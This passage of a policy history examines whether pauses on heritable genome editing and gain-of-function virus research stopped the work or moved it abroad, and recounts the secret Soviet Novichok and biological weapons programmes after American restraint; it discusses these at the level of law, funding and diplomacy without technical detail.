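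A promise by the Chinese government to wait would have added little to its health ministry's existing ban, as the critics said. But they judged the proposal by the most recent violation. National promises would matter more against a company that openly looks for a country with looser rules, because a government that had promised to wait could not easily welcome it. No group of governments ever took up the plan.

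### What national laws allow

In *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020) looked for laws, regulations, guidelines and treaties in 106 countries and found relevant documents in 96. Seventy-five of those countries prohibited heritable editing, and none explicitly permitted it. The rules on laboratory research varied much more, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*.

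| Policy in the 96 countries | Editing embryos for research | Using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited, no exceptions | 19 | 70 |
| Prohibited, with exceptions | 4 | 5 |
| Explicitly permitted | 11 | 0 |
| No policy, or unclear | 62 | 21 |

Two of the survey's four authors worked for the center, which campaigns against heritable editing. Their counts are still the best available, but they cover only written policies. Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021), in *Response to Levrier re*, told a critic that they had classified what each document currently allowed, without guessing how a court or parliament might change it. A guideline with no penalty counts the same as a law that carries a prison term, so China would have counted as prohibiting heritable editing even in 2018. The table also lists twenty-one countries that had no clear rule and ten more with no relevant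 document.

Since the end of 2015, the US Congress has included a provision in its yearly spending bill that forbids the FDA to consider any application for a trial involving embryos with a heritable change. The FDA must treat such an application as if it had never received it. Starting a trial without an application is unlawful, so the provision works as a ban, but Congress has to renew it every year. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out of a draft bill, and the full committee restored it within two weeks. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that the measure had "held a line" and bought time for public discussion, although he thought too little discussion had taken place.

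South Africa may have moved towards permitting heritable editing in 2024, possibly by accident. That May, its national research ethics council published guidelines listing conditions for research on heritable editing. In October, Françoise Baylis and Katie Hasson, who helped write the survey, warned in The Conversation that the guidelines made South Africa the first country to explicitly permit the creation of genetically modified children. But guidelines cannot override an Act of Parliament, and the National Health Act restricts the manipulation of embryos' genetic material.

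Lawyers disagree about what that Act covers. It forbids such manipulation "for the purpose of the reproductive cloning of a human being", which on a plain reading would not apply to editing. But the Act defines reproductive cloning so broadly that it may include any genetic manipulation meant to produce a child. Nobody is known to have relied on the guidelines to start a pregnancy, but a clinic could at least use them to argue that South Africa had agreed to consider heritable editing.

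### Companies looking for a place to work

In May 2025 three organisations that represent cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. One was the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, whose chairman had made the first appeal a decade earlier. The three organisations' leaders estimated that it would "take much more than a decade" to understand the risks fully. A disaster with an edited baby could frighten the public away from treatments for patients, so their support for restraint doesn't depend on altruism alone and is probably more durable.

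Within months, NPR (2025) reported on the first company to announce publicly that it would try to create gene-edited babies. Its founder, Cathy Tie, named it Manhattan Project and said she wanted to work "in the light". Other companies were also becoming known. Observers told NPR that the Trump administration, which favoured deregulation and fertility treatment, might loosen the American rules.

| Company | What it or its founders want | Where they have considered working |
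|---|---|---|
| Preventive | To find out whether editing can safely correct serious genetic conditions | Reportedly the United Arab Emirates |
| Bootstrap Bio | To make genetic technology widespread, including for height and intelligence | Próspera, an economic zone in Honduras, for trials on adults |
| Nucleostream | Enhancement, according to a talk by its co-founder Max Berry | Unnamed foreign countries |
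| Origin Genomics, Tie's later company | To correct disease-causing genes in embryos | The United States only |

Preventive has received attention partly because of its backers, who include Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by AllSides, a site that compares news coverage. The United Arab Emirates is one of the five countries in Baylis's survey whose prohibition allows exceptions. However, considering a place is very different from opening a clinic there, and Bootstrap Bio's interest in Próspera was in editing adults, which is not heritable editing.

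Berry told an audience in Berkeley in June 2025 that with good funding someone could probably implant edited embryos abroad within one or two years. He also said that editing to prevent disease offered little benefit, because couples could already test their embryos, and that the people in the room mostly wanted smarter babies. If he is right about demand, the market would be larger than the few couples who need editing to avoid a disease. But hundreds or thousands of genes influence intelligence, so nobody currently knows how to edit an embryo to make a noticeably smarter child.

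Tie's first company closed after a dispute with her co-founder, and she launched Origin Genomics in March 2026. Biopolitical Times' *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, a hostile account published by the Center for Genetics and Society, reports that she hopes to use state "Right to Try" laws to get past the federal restriction. These laws let patients take some unapproved treatments, but usually only those that have passed a first safety trial in people. No method of editing embryos has done that, so the plan looks weak under current laws. Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, reported that the company was still testing its technology on cells in New York that September.

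Patents are a less visible restraint. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts, which licenses two of the most promising newer tools, told Undark that its written licences prohibit any use for human germline modification. Such a licence can bind a company even in a country with no relevant law, if the company needs the licence and the patent applies there. Academic laboratories can use the tools for internal research without such a licence.

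### Better editing in 2026

In 2020 Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University used CRISPR to try to repair a gene for blindness in embryos. The repair failed in about half of them, and some lost an entire chromosome. The group then tried base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. In work posted online in 2026, the group used it to change two genes, one linked to heart disease and one to haemoglobin production, and found none of the earlier large-scale damage. Some embryos were still mosaics, and Egli told The New York Times that nobody would be using the method in clinics tomorrow.

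Because the US government does not fund such research on embryos, Nucleus Genomics will support Egli's next experiments. The company sells embryo screening and describes a future business in "Genetic Optimization". The funding rule left the research legal but gave more influence over it to a company with an interest in selling the result, which the rule's supporters probably did not want.

Kathy Niakan's group at the University of Cambridge also used base editing on human embryos in 2026, and the university noted that British law does not allow the method in reproduction. Alexis Komor, a biochemist in San Diego, said of the Columbia work that "the cat's out of the bag" in Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*. Knoepfler (2026) called for a temporary moratorium in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations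 on ethical boundaries*.

Fyodor Urnov, who had joined Lanphier's appeal in 2015, was still opposed eleven years later. He told The New York Times that ordinary fertility treatment with screening made far more sense, and that the new work was a manual for people who wanted to improve babies. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist in Oregon who advises Preventive, called the method promising. Both are respected specialists, so the supporters of eventual use can no longer be described as a few outsiders.

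### Failure, or a norm with teeth?

The norm was meant to prevent anyone from being born with untested changes to their DNA, and three children were, so the case that it failed is straightforward. Several scientists knew of He Jiankui's plan or the pregnancy beforehand, but private disapproval did not stop him. Companies now publicly discuss heritable editing, which he carried out in secret.

Others think the norm gained force when He Jiankui violated it. No major scientific body defended him. China turned a ministry rule into a criminal law, and Russia refused the next applicant. The 2023 London summit was also more cautious than the one in Hong Kong. Its organising committee called heritable editing unacceptable at that time and said that the evidence of safety and the public debate were both incomplete.

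The absence of known repeats is better evidence for restraint here than it was for cloning, where technical difficulty explains much of the record. He Jiankui's small team managed two pregnancies within about two years, using a cheap tool and ordinary fertility methods. Many clinics could presumably have done something equally crude since then. Fear of harming a child must explain some of their reluctance, and the shortage of couples with a medical need must explain more. But some people, such as Rebrikov, wanted to proceed and stopped when a government said no. A secret birth remains possible.

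The violation seems to have strengthened the rules on individual scientists, above all in China, but it did much less to settle what should happen if editing becomes safe. Almost every official statement since 2015 has been based partly on the danger of editing, a reason that weakens as the technique improves. According to *Global Governance of Human Genome Editing* (2021), all nations agreed that heritable editing should not proceed yet, but they were likely to diverge once somebody showed that it was safe and effective. A country that still refused to allow it would then face the usual problem of unilateral restraint, because its citizens could go to a clinic abroad to have a gene-edited child, and border controls could not keep the edited genes out.

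## Did the pauses on gain-of-function research stop the work or move it?

A dangerous virus could cross a border even more easily than an edited gene, so a country gains little safety by giving up such viruses if a laboratory abroad keeps making them. Scientists and the US government have halted some gain-of-function research three times, through a voluntary pause in 2012, a funding pause in 2014 and a presidential order in 2025. The halts delayed some projects and changed others. There is little sign that they drove work abroad, although the evidence is poor. When officials decided which projects the limits covered, they left out some of the ones that worried critics most, and this problem is better documented.

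### Thirty-nine virologists stop for a year

In late 2011 two teams were trying to publish experiments on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Both teams had altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* identifies the lead scientists as Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands. The NIH had supported both projects.

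The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, first recommended that the journals leave out details that could help someone misuse the work. But in March 2012 it voted unanimously to recommend full publication of one revised paper, and 12 to 6 to recommend it for the other (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). Both papers appeared that spring.

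While the board was still deliberating, the two lead scientists and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause starting in January 2012. They would not do research that made H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, or experiment with live viruses already known to spread between ferrets. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and let others discuss the risks, much as Berg's group had done before Asilomar, but they did not concede that the work was unsafe.

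Sixty days was not long enough for governments to write rules. Almost eight months after the original deadline, three leading flu researchers called for the work to resume, saying the conditions for this "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". In January 2013 the original thirty-nine signatories and one new one declared the pause over. One reason they gave was that the NIH had consulted flu scientists from several countries about draft rules in December. The NIH issued the final American rules on 21 February, about a month after the pause ended.

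The pause lasted a year, six times as long as the scientists had promised, and Epstein records no breach. But it bound only the people who signed it, and it came too late to keep the method secret, since the two papers were published midway through. It therefore did little to address the fear that a terrorist would copy the experiments, but for that year the signatories' laboratories did not add to the risk of an accident.

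The American rules of 2013 set the pattern for later ones. A project expected to make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals needed approval from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the NIH's parent department, and had to meet seven criteria. The most important was that the virus could arise through natural evolution. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle. If a virus would never appear in nature, studying it offers little protection, and it could cause an outbreak mainly by escaping from the laboratory that made it. After a second bird flu, H7N9, killed people in China that year, HHS extended the rules to cover it.

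### Three years without federal money

The next halt followed accidents in American government laboratories. In June 2014 staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta were exposed to anthrax. In July it emerged that the CDC had sent another laboratory flu samples contaminated with H5N1, and somebody found old vials of smallpox virus in a cardboard box on the NIH campus. None of the accidents involved an enhanced virus, but they showed that people make mistakes even in the best laboratories, which is how The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* puts the critics' point.

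One group of scientists, the Cambridge Working Group, wanted researchers to stop creating potential pandemic viruses until somebody had objectively assessed the risks and compared the experiments with safer ones. Another, Scientists for Science, whose members included Kawaoka and Fouchier, replied that such work was essential and could be done safely. It also argued that nobody could weigh the risks and benefits accurately, because the results were so hard to predict. When the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch presented risk estimates at a workshop the next year, Fouchier said he preferred "no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense".

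The government responded that October by pausing new funding for work that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It also asked scientists to halt current studies voluntarily, according to MPR News' *U.S. temporarily halts funding for controversial virus research* (2014). The pause applied to every federal agency, although only HHS had funded the flu experiments that started the argument. Agency heads could exempt only "urgently necessary" work, and Epstein stresses "urgently" because a project that could wait for the new policy did not qualify.

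During the consultations that followed, the National Academies held two symposia, a contractor called Gryphon Scientific delivered a risk-benefit analysis in April 2016, and the NSABB made its recommendations that May. The White House published guidance in January 2017, and HHS adopted its own version in December, which ended the pause for that department. No other agency adopted a version, so the pause technically continued in the rest of the government, though nobody there was known to want to do the work.

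Unlike the recombinant DNA pause, this halt lasted until the government had met the condition it set at the start. It also delayed at least two proposed projects, which went to the new review in 2018. HHS approved both after asking for changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks. The researchers evidently still wanted federal funding after more than three years, so they had not simply moved the projects elsewhere, though they may have done related work with other funds in the meantime.

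### Four reviews in seven years

The 2017 system replaced the list of viruses with a definition. A project needed review if it was likely to produce an enhanced germ that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. This was sensible, because an experiment can turn a harmless-looking virus into a dangerous one. But the definition required predicting how transmissible and how virulent a germ would be before it existed, and the agency that wanted to fund the project made those predictions first. A panel higher up in the department saw the project only if the agency referred it.

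HHS reviewed four projects in the seven years after the system began. It approved two in 2018, funded only the less risky parts of a third that was submitted in 2019, and turned down a fourth in 2024. The review therefore did restrict some of the projects that reached it, but too few did. Epstein reports that the low number surprised people who had helped write the policy.

A survey of biosafety professionals suggests that many more projects should have been referred. Of 361 respondents, 63 said their institutions did research that might create enhanced pandemic germs, though some probably worked at the same place and some may have misunderstood the definition. Epstein is not reassured by these explanations, because either the government was missing most of the work it meant to check or the people responsible for laboratory safety did not understand the rule.

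The COVID-19 pandemic also exposed a gap in the definition. The new coronavirus spread very easily but was only modestly virulent, so a project to create a similar virus might not have met the requirement of high virulence. In 2023 the NSABB recommended also covering germs that were moderately transmissible and moderately virulent. It also recommended ending the exemptions for disease surveillance and vaccine work, arguing that a virus made for those purposes could be just as dangerous.

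A revised policy in May 2024 adopted much of this but dropped the "No Blue Sky" principle without explanation. Epstein thinks this was a serious mistake, because researchers could now argue that the potential value of basic knowledge justified creating a germ that nature never would. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the Trump administration ordered its replacement the day before.

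### The grant to Wuhan

The most bitter argument about the pause is over work it did not stop. The NIH funded a project on bat coronaviruses led by EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit, which passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Researchers there made hybrids of bat coronaviruses and tested whether the hybrids could infect mice engineered to carry a human protein that such viruses use to enter cells.

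According to *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, published by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, EcoHealth disclosed in May 2016 that its Chinese partners had already built some SARS-like hybrids, and it proposed further experiments. NIH managers sent the proposal to an internal committee, which let it go ahead. The NIH decided that the work was not subject to the funding pause, and later that it did not need review under the 2017 system. However, if any hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus, the Wuhan laboratory had to stop and report it.

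At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that the Wuhan work was gain-of-function research, and Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute that paid for it, insisted that it was not. Epstein thinks they were using the term in different senses. Paul meant any research that made a virus more harmful, which included the Wuhan work. Fauci meant research that the policy required HHS to review, and the NIH had decided that the Wuhan work did not need that review. Ralph Baric, an American virologist who worked on the project, has offered another reason for excluding it, which is that its viruses could already use human receptors, unlike the H5N1 viruses that had prompted the debate.

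Epstein concludes that the NIH was within its rights, given how much judgement the wording required. That reading of the rules is fair, but it does little to defend them. The pause covered projects that officials could "reasonably" expect to enhance a virus. The NIH included a limit on growth, which showed that it thought enhancement was at least possible. But the agency that had chosen to fund the work also decided whether enhancement was reasonably expected, and no outsider had to agree.

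None of this settles where COVID-19 came from. Many virologists think the virus passed from bats to people through another animal at a market in Wuhan. Several US agencies, including the CIA, favour a laboratory origin, with low or moderate confidence. The NIH has said that the viruses in the project it funded were too genetically different to have produced the pandemic virus. If so, that project was not the source, but this doesn't rule out other work at the institute that the NIH neither funded nor saw. Epstein, writing five years after the outbreak, found no definitive evidence either way. Knowing the virus's origin would not, by itself, show whether the NIH had applied its own rule correctly.

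The funding record does not support the claim that the American pause sent dangerous research to China, for which Wuhan is sometimes cited as proof. The pause failed in Wuhan because of the decision about which projects to cover. The money was American, so the pause could have stopped the work there as easily as in North Carolina if the NIH had judged that it qualified.

### An order, and forty suspended grants

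President Donald Trump's executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), signed on 5 May, required agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern", such as China, and in other countries without adequate oversight. It also required them to suspend such research in the United States until the White House had a new policy, due in 120 days. An experiment counted as dangerous if it "could result in significant societal consequences", a phrase the order did not define, and if it sought or achieved one of seven outcomes, including greater transmissibility, drug resistance and the ability to infect new species.

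The NIH carried out the order strictly, at least on paper. Its *Implementation Update* (2025), issued on 18 June, gave scientists twelve days to check their own projects and ruled out requests for exceptions. The notice also covered collaborations that involved no NIH money. This closed off a way around funding limits that American stem-cell scientists had often used, in which foreign partners did the work that federal grants could not pay for.

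In July the NIH suspended about forty grants, and people on both sides of the debate objected to the list. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least twenty-two tuberculosis projects on it. Most of these used standard methods to study how the bacterium resists drugs or evades the immune system, which it already does in patients. The group cited a *Washington Post* report that the NIH's deputy director had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the agency's reviewers considered safe. The NIH had flagged another 172 grants for possible suspension.

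Critics of gain-of-function research were just as unhappy, because hardly any of the suspended projects involved viruses. *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025) quotes Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, who said that dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu met the definition. Ebright accused the NIH staff in charge of virology of having "simply nullified the executive order" by not reporting them. He is a long-standing opponent of the research, and the staff may have read the vague definition differently. The NIH had stopped work on a disease that kills more than a million people a year while, according to its critics, continuing to fund the kind of experiment that prompted the order.

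The White House missed its deadline of 2 September 2025. By then the NIH had dismissed Bryce Nickels and Edward Hammond, two advisers who wanted tighter limits. Nickels told Britschgi that the main disputes had been about how much the public could see and whether agencies could bypass the rules for national security reasons.

### The policy in force in late 2026

The White House approved the new policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) permanently prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, so it is no longer a pause. It treats two categories differently:

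- Research that aims at one of the seven outcomes, achieves it or has a substantial risk of doing so, and could seriously harm society, can get no federal money.
- Research that could potentially have such a result may get money, but only after a new federal board has checked the plans for keeping it out of the first category.

Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals fall into either category, and their institutions must certify the answer. The board may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists say fall into neither. A scientist or institution that gives a false answer can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. In an emergency, officials can ask the board for a faster review, but they cannot skip the review, which the 2014 exemption allowed agency heads to do.

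These checks are stronger than the earlier ones, but they still start with researchers judging their own work, and the funding agencies set up the board and make the final decision on each grant. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from the health department's emergency preparedness office (ASPR), calls the policy "a single, clear standard". That seems optimistic, because a scientist still has to guess whether an unfinished experiment could cause "significant negative societal consequences", even though the policy explains the phrase with examples such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals.

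| Limit | Work it covered | Who first decided whether a project was covered |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause, 2012–2013 | Making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals | The scientists who signed |
| Funding pause, from 2014 | Making influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible | The funding agency |
| HHS review, from 2017 | Enhancing a germ until it is highly transmissible and highly virulent in people | The funding agency |
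| Executive order, 2025 | Seven outcomes in any infectious agent or toxin, if the consequences could be significant | NIH staff and grant holders |
| Policy of July 2026 | Nearly the same seven outcomes | Researchers and their institutions, subject to audit |

The old suspension continued after the policy came out. In its notice of 28 July, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH said that flagged projects would stay on hold until it had detailed instructions and the new board existed. The board was due in October 2026 and the instructions in November, although another passage of the policy gives agencies until January 2027. Some of the tuberculosis researchers may therefore have waited well over a year to learn whether their work was dangerous.

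### Two complaints about the same rules

Virologists and microbiologists say that vague limits stop useful work. The NIH gave their main argument when it announced the 2014 pause, saying it had funded gain-of-function studies because they help scientists judge which new germs could cause a pandemic, according to CenterWatch's *U.S. government institutes funding pause on gain-of-function research*. Some defenders add that basic knowledge has a value nobody can calculate in advance. *COVID-19 and the gain of function debates* argues that better safety depends on defining more precisely which experiments are a concern.

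The 2025 suspensions made this complaint much more convincing. The American Society for Microbiology led a letter protesting that the suspended grants included research "long recognized as essential to public health". It also objected to the 2026 policy. Its strategy chief told CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota news service, that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on work that helps prevent disease (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

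Critics of the research reply that the limits have stopped too little. They say that the exemptions were generous, the reviews were rare, and the agency that had already chosen to support a project decided whether it needed another review. Their best evidence is the Wuhan grant and the four reviews in seven years. Some virologists privately concede part of the case. They told The New Atlantis that leading journals prefer experiments with real viruses to computer simulations, which tempts scientists to choose the riskier method when a safer one would do.

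Both complaints can be true, because a vague rule can be too broad for one project and too narrow for another, and the people applying it have a lot of freedom to get the result they want. In 2016 the NIH wanted to continue a coronavirus project and found that the pause did not cover it. In 2025 its political leaders wanted a list of suspended grants and identified tuberculosis projects for it. A more precise definition would help, but every attempt since 2013 has had to rely on somebody's prediction of how an experiment will turn out. Epstein defends this on the ground that nobody can wait for an experiment's result before deciding whether to allow it. Who makes the prediction therefore matters at least as much as how the rule is worded, and an independent body with no stake in the grant would be the obvious choice. Creating one outside the funding agencies would take an Act of Congress.

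### What would show that the work had moved?

If the pauses pushed research abroad, the United States should have had fewer projects, and other countries more, than they would have had without the pauses. Suppose, as an invented example, that a pause cuts American projects from 20 to 8 while foreign projects rise from 20 to 26. If a similar, unrestricted kind of virology grew by 20% abroad over the same years, foreign projects would probably have reached 24 without the pause. That would suggest that only two of the twelve lost American projects moved abroad, rather than six.

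A count of papers by country can show whether a pause stopped the work or moved it only if it covers the years before and after the pause and includes a similar field that was not paused. Furman and colleagues could make that comparison for stem cells because they had a well-defined field, hundreds of papers and a similar field that Bush had not restricted. Gain-of-function virology lacks a clear boundary. Scientists use the term for any change that gives an organism a new property, which includes a great deal of harmless work. The narrow category that HHS reviewed produced four projects in seven years, so few that one laboratory's decision could look like a national trend.

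The other evidence is indirect. Flu research was already international before any pause, since one of the two original H5N1 experiments was done at a Dutch institution with American funding. The 2012 signatories resumed work once rules were in place in some countries and nearly in place in others, which suggests they expected to continue where they were. Unlike the Dutch biologists who took their recombinant DNA experiments abroad, no scientist is documented as having left the United States to escape the 2014 pause. Shea's warning that the work might move to countries with fewer restrictions was reasonable but remains unproven.

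Foreign governments have not clearly followed the American example either. The 2026 policy "encourages global cessation" of dangerous gain-of-function research, and MyChesCo's *HHS Bars Federal Funding for High-Risk Gain-of-Function Research* reports that the administration asked other countries to adopt similar limits. It offered them nothing in return and had no way to check what they did. When the United States stops funding foreign laboratories, it also gives up its right to set conditions on their work. The NIH's instruction to Wuhan to stop if a virus grew too well was a weak safeguard, but the NIH cannot impose even that on a laboratory funded entirely by its own government.

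American scientists can also avoid the limits without going abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that no general federal law governs laboratory safety, and that privately funded work is mostly uncontrolled unless it involves certain listed germs and toxins. Trump's order called for a plan to limit private research, due by about the start of November 2025. The new policy, issued the following July, only assigned a working group to explore the options. Universities with federal grants must now report any privately funded work of this kind once a year, but companies that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to apply similar checks.

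## What happened when the United States stopped making chemical weapons and the Soviet Union did not?

The United States made no new lethal chemical weapons from 1969 to 1987, and in those years the Soviet Union secretly developed a new family of nerve agents. This is a clear case of a foreign government continuing work that Americans had given up, whereas no such case has been proven for the pauses on gain-of-function research. The Soviet Union went further with biological weapons. After signing a treaty against them in 1972, it built the largest programme any country has had. But it is hard to show that American restraint caused any of this, and in 1993 the United States and Russia both signed a treaty to destroy all their chemical weapons.

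### The rules before 1969

Because the Geneva Protocol banned only use in war, a country could join it and still prepare for germ warfare. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the first secret order for a Soviet biological weapons programme to 1928, the year the country joined the Protocol. In 1938 the defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, said in a speech that the Soviet Union still observed the Protocol but was "fully prepared" to use such weapons on an enemy who used them first. The speech embarrassed other Soviet leaders, who had been telling the world that only capitalist countries had them. By early 1970, thirty-nine of the Protocol's eighty-four members had formally reserved the right to retaliate.

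Leaving research unrestricted allowed one country to discover new chemical weapons without others knowing. In the late 1930s, German chemists looking for insecticides discovered the first nerve agents. According to Leitenberg's *A History of the Soviet and Russian Chemical Weapons Program* (2019), no Allied government had found these chemicals or knew that Germany had them. In 1945, Soviet troops captured a German nerve agent factory and shipped it east with its staff, but the Soviet Union took another ten years to start production.

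Britain gave up more than the Protocol required. In 1956 ministers decided to stop making chemical weapons and get rid of the stocks, largely to save money. The government laboratory at Porton Down continued research on protection. British chemists had discovered the group of nerve agents that includes VX, and Britain shared the discovery with the United States, which made VX in quantity from 1961. Britain risked little by stopping, because a close ally still had the weapons and could retaliate with them. The British case is therefore weak evidence about what happens when only an enemy continues.

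### Nixon's two decisions

When Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, the government had not reviewed its chemical and biological weapons policies for more than fifteen years, according to Public Papers of the Presidents' *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969). The subject had become a political problem, as thousands of sheep had died near an Army test site in Utah after a nerve agent test in 1968, and protesters objected to the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. The Pentagon insisted it needed such weapons to match the Soviet Union, but Nixon overruled it, according to Time's *Banning the Germs*.

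Three months after renouncing biological weapons in November 1969, Nixon also gave up toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The military destroyed its stocks over the next few years. His promise not to use chemical weapons first changed much less. The United States had often made the same promise about lethal chemicals, and Nixon extended it to chemicals that only incapacitate people, but not to tear gas or herbicides.

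The statement did not outlaw the production of chemical weapons, but the Army stopped making them for eighteen years. In 1975 Congress strengthened the halt by refusing to pay for a new type, called binary weapons, unless the president certified that they were essential to the national interest. A binary weapon keeps two less poisonous ingredients apart until someone fires it.

The halt did not cover research, so the Army went on developing binary weapons throughout the 1970s. It also kept a stockpile that Leitenberg puts at about 31,000 tonnes. A Soviet planner would have seen that the United States still had plenty of chemical weapons and was designing better ones.

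Biological weapons were easier to renounce than chemical weapons. American commanders doubted they would be reliable in battle, and the country had nuclear weapons to deter a germ attack. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, also argued that developing a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mainly help countries that could not afford nuclear ones. If he was right, the United States was better off stopping even if the Soviet Union continued, as in the "harmony" game described earlier.

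According to the US State Department's official history, Nixon's announcement was also meant to prepare the Senate to ratify a new treaty on biological weapons and the Geneva Protocol, which the United States had signed in 1925 but never joined. The Senate approved neither until December 1974, after Nixon had resigned.

### The Novichok agents

In May 1971, eighteen months after Nixon's announcement, the Soviet leadership approved a secret programme called Foliant to develop a fourth generation of chemical weapons. The first three were the gases of the First World War, the German nerve agents and the group that includes VX. Leitenberg reports that chemists made hundreds of related compounds, which became known as Novichok, or "newcomer". The programme was legal, since no treaty yet restricted the development of chemical weapons.

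A second decree, in March 1983, ordered binary versions. One aim was to catch up with the Americans, who had three binary weapons in development. The Soviet government was also negotiating a ban on chemical weapons, and another aim was to use ingredients that looked like ordinary industrial chemicals, so that inspectors under a future treaty would not recognise them.

The Soviet program continued under Mikhail Gorbachev, who became leader in 1985. In 1986 the government built a pilot plant for Novichok agents at Nukus in Uzbekistan. In April 1987 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union was ending all production of chemical weapons. Four years later he secretly awarded the Lenin Prize to the director of the main chemical weapons institute and two generals for developing the new agents. One of the recipients, Anatoly Kuntsevich, then took charge of Russia's compliance with the chemical and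 biological treaties.

Outsiders learned about the programme from Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist at the institute whose job was to make sure that no traces of the agents escaped into the air or water. He published articles in the Moscow press in 1991 and 1992, and Arab News' *The scientist who leaked Russia's Novichok 'conspiracy'* quotes his later admission that he had taken part in "a conspiracy against the future convention on chemical weapons". Security officers came to his Moscow flat in autumn 1992. The authorities prosecuted him for revealing state secrets, which more or less confirmed that the secrets existed, but dropped the case in 1994.

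The programme's existence is not in serious doubt, but the details remain uncertain. Leitenberg reports that Russian officials admitted the work to the United States in private talks in 1994, describing it as legitimate. Some Russian experts still doubt parts of the story. The chemist Anton Utkin, a former United Nations inspector in Iraq, points out that Mirzayanov and two other scientists who have spoken publicly strongly contradict one another.

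### A treaty signed and broken

The Soviet record on biological weapons is worse because the Soviet Union broke a treaty. In 1969, Britain proposed banning biological weapons separately from chemical weapons. Its draft covered research and included inspections. Leitenberg describes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* how the American and Soviet negotiators dropped both provisions. The Biological Weapons Convention, which both countries signed in April 1972, bans developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons but does not make anyone responsible for checking compliance.

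At the end of 1971, a few months before the convention was signed, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological programme. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug business but took orders from the Ministry of Defence. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes it as part of a network of nearly fifty institutes and factories, in addition to the military's own laboratories. The convention came into force in March 1975, a month after Soviet biologists at Asilomar accepted the safety rules for civilian recombinant DNA work.

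Zilinskas traces the expansion partly to scientists who wanted money. For decades the government had suppressed genetics in favour of the crank theories of Trofim Lysenko, and by 1970 Soviet biology was far behind. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with access to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, reportedly argued that the country needed genetic engineering for weapons. He is quoted, possibly wrongly, as saying that officials would not pay for ten drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

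Western governments had suspicions but little proof. In 1979 anthrax killed at least sixty-six people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The spores had escaped from a military laboratory, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the main institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme.

American and British leaders and officials raised the Soviet biological weapons programme with Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times from May 1990 to July 1991. Gorbachev denied that it existed. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, has published a memo about biological weapons that a Politburo member sent Gorbachev on 15 May 1990. Seventeen days later, Gorbachev and President George Bush signed an agreement in Washington to destroy most of both countries' chemical weapons.

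Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had broken the treaty and promised to shut it down. Russia agreed that year to let British and American experts visit its military laboratories, but then stalled until the talks collapsed. Under Vladimir Putin the government went back to claiming that all the work had been defensive.

### Did American restraint make any difference in Moscow?

The dates fit the view that restraint invites a rival to take advantage. Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, and within about two years the Soviet leadership had approved both Foliant and the biological expansion. Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that they had to "string along with the capitalists" while continuing massive military programmes, to gain the upper hand by the mid-1980s. A secret weapon that the Americans had stopped working on would have suited this plan.

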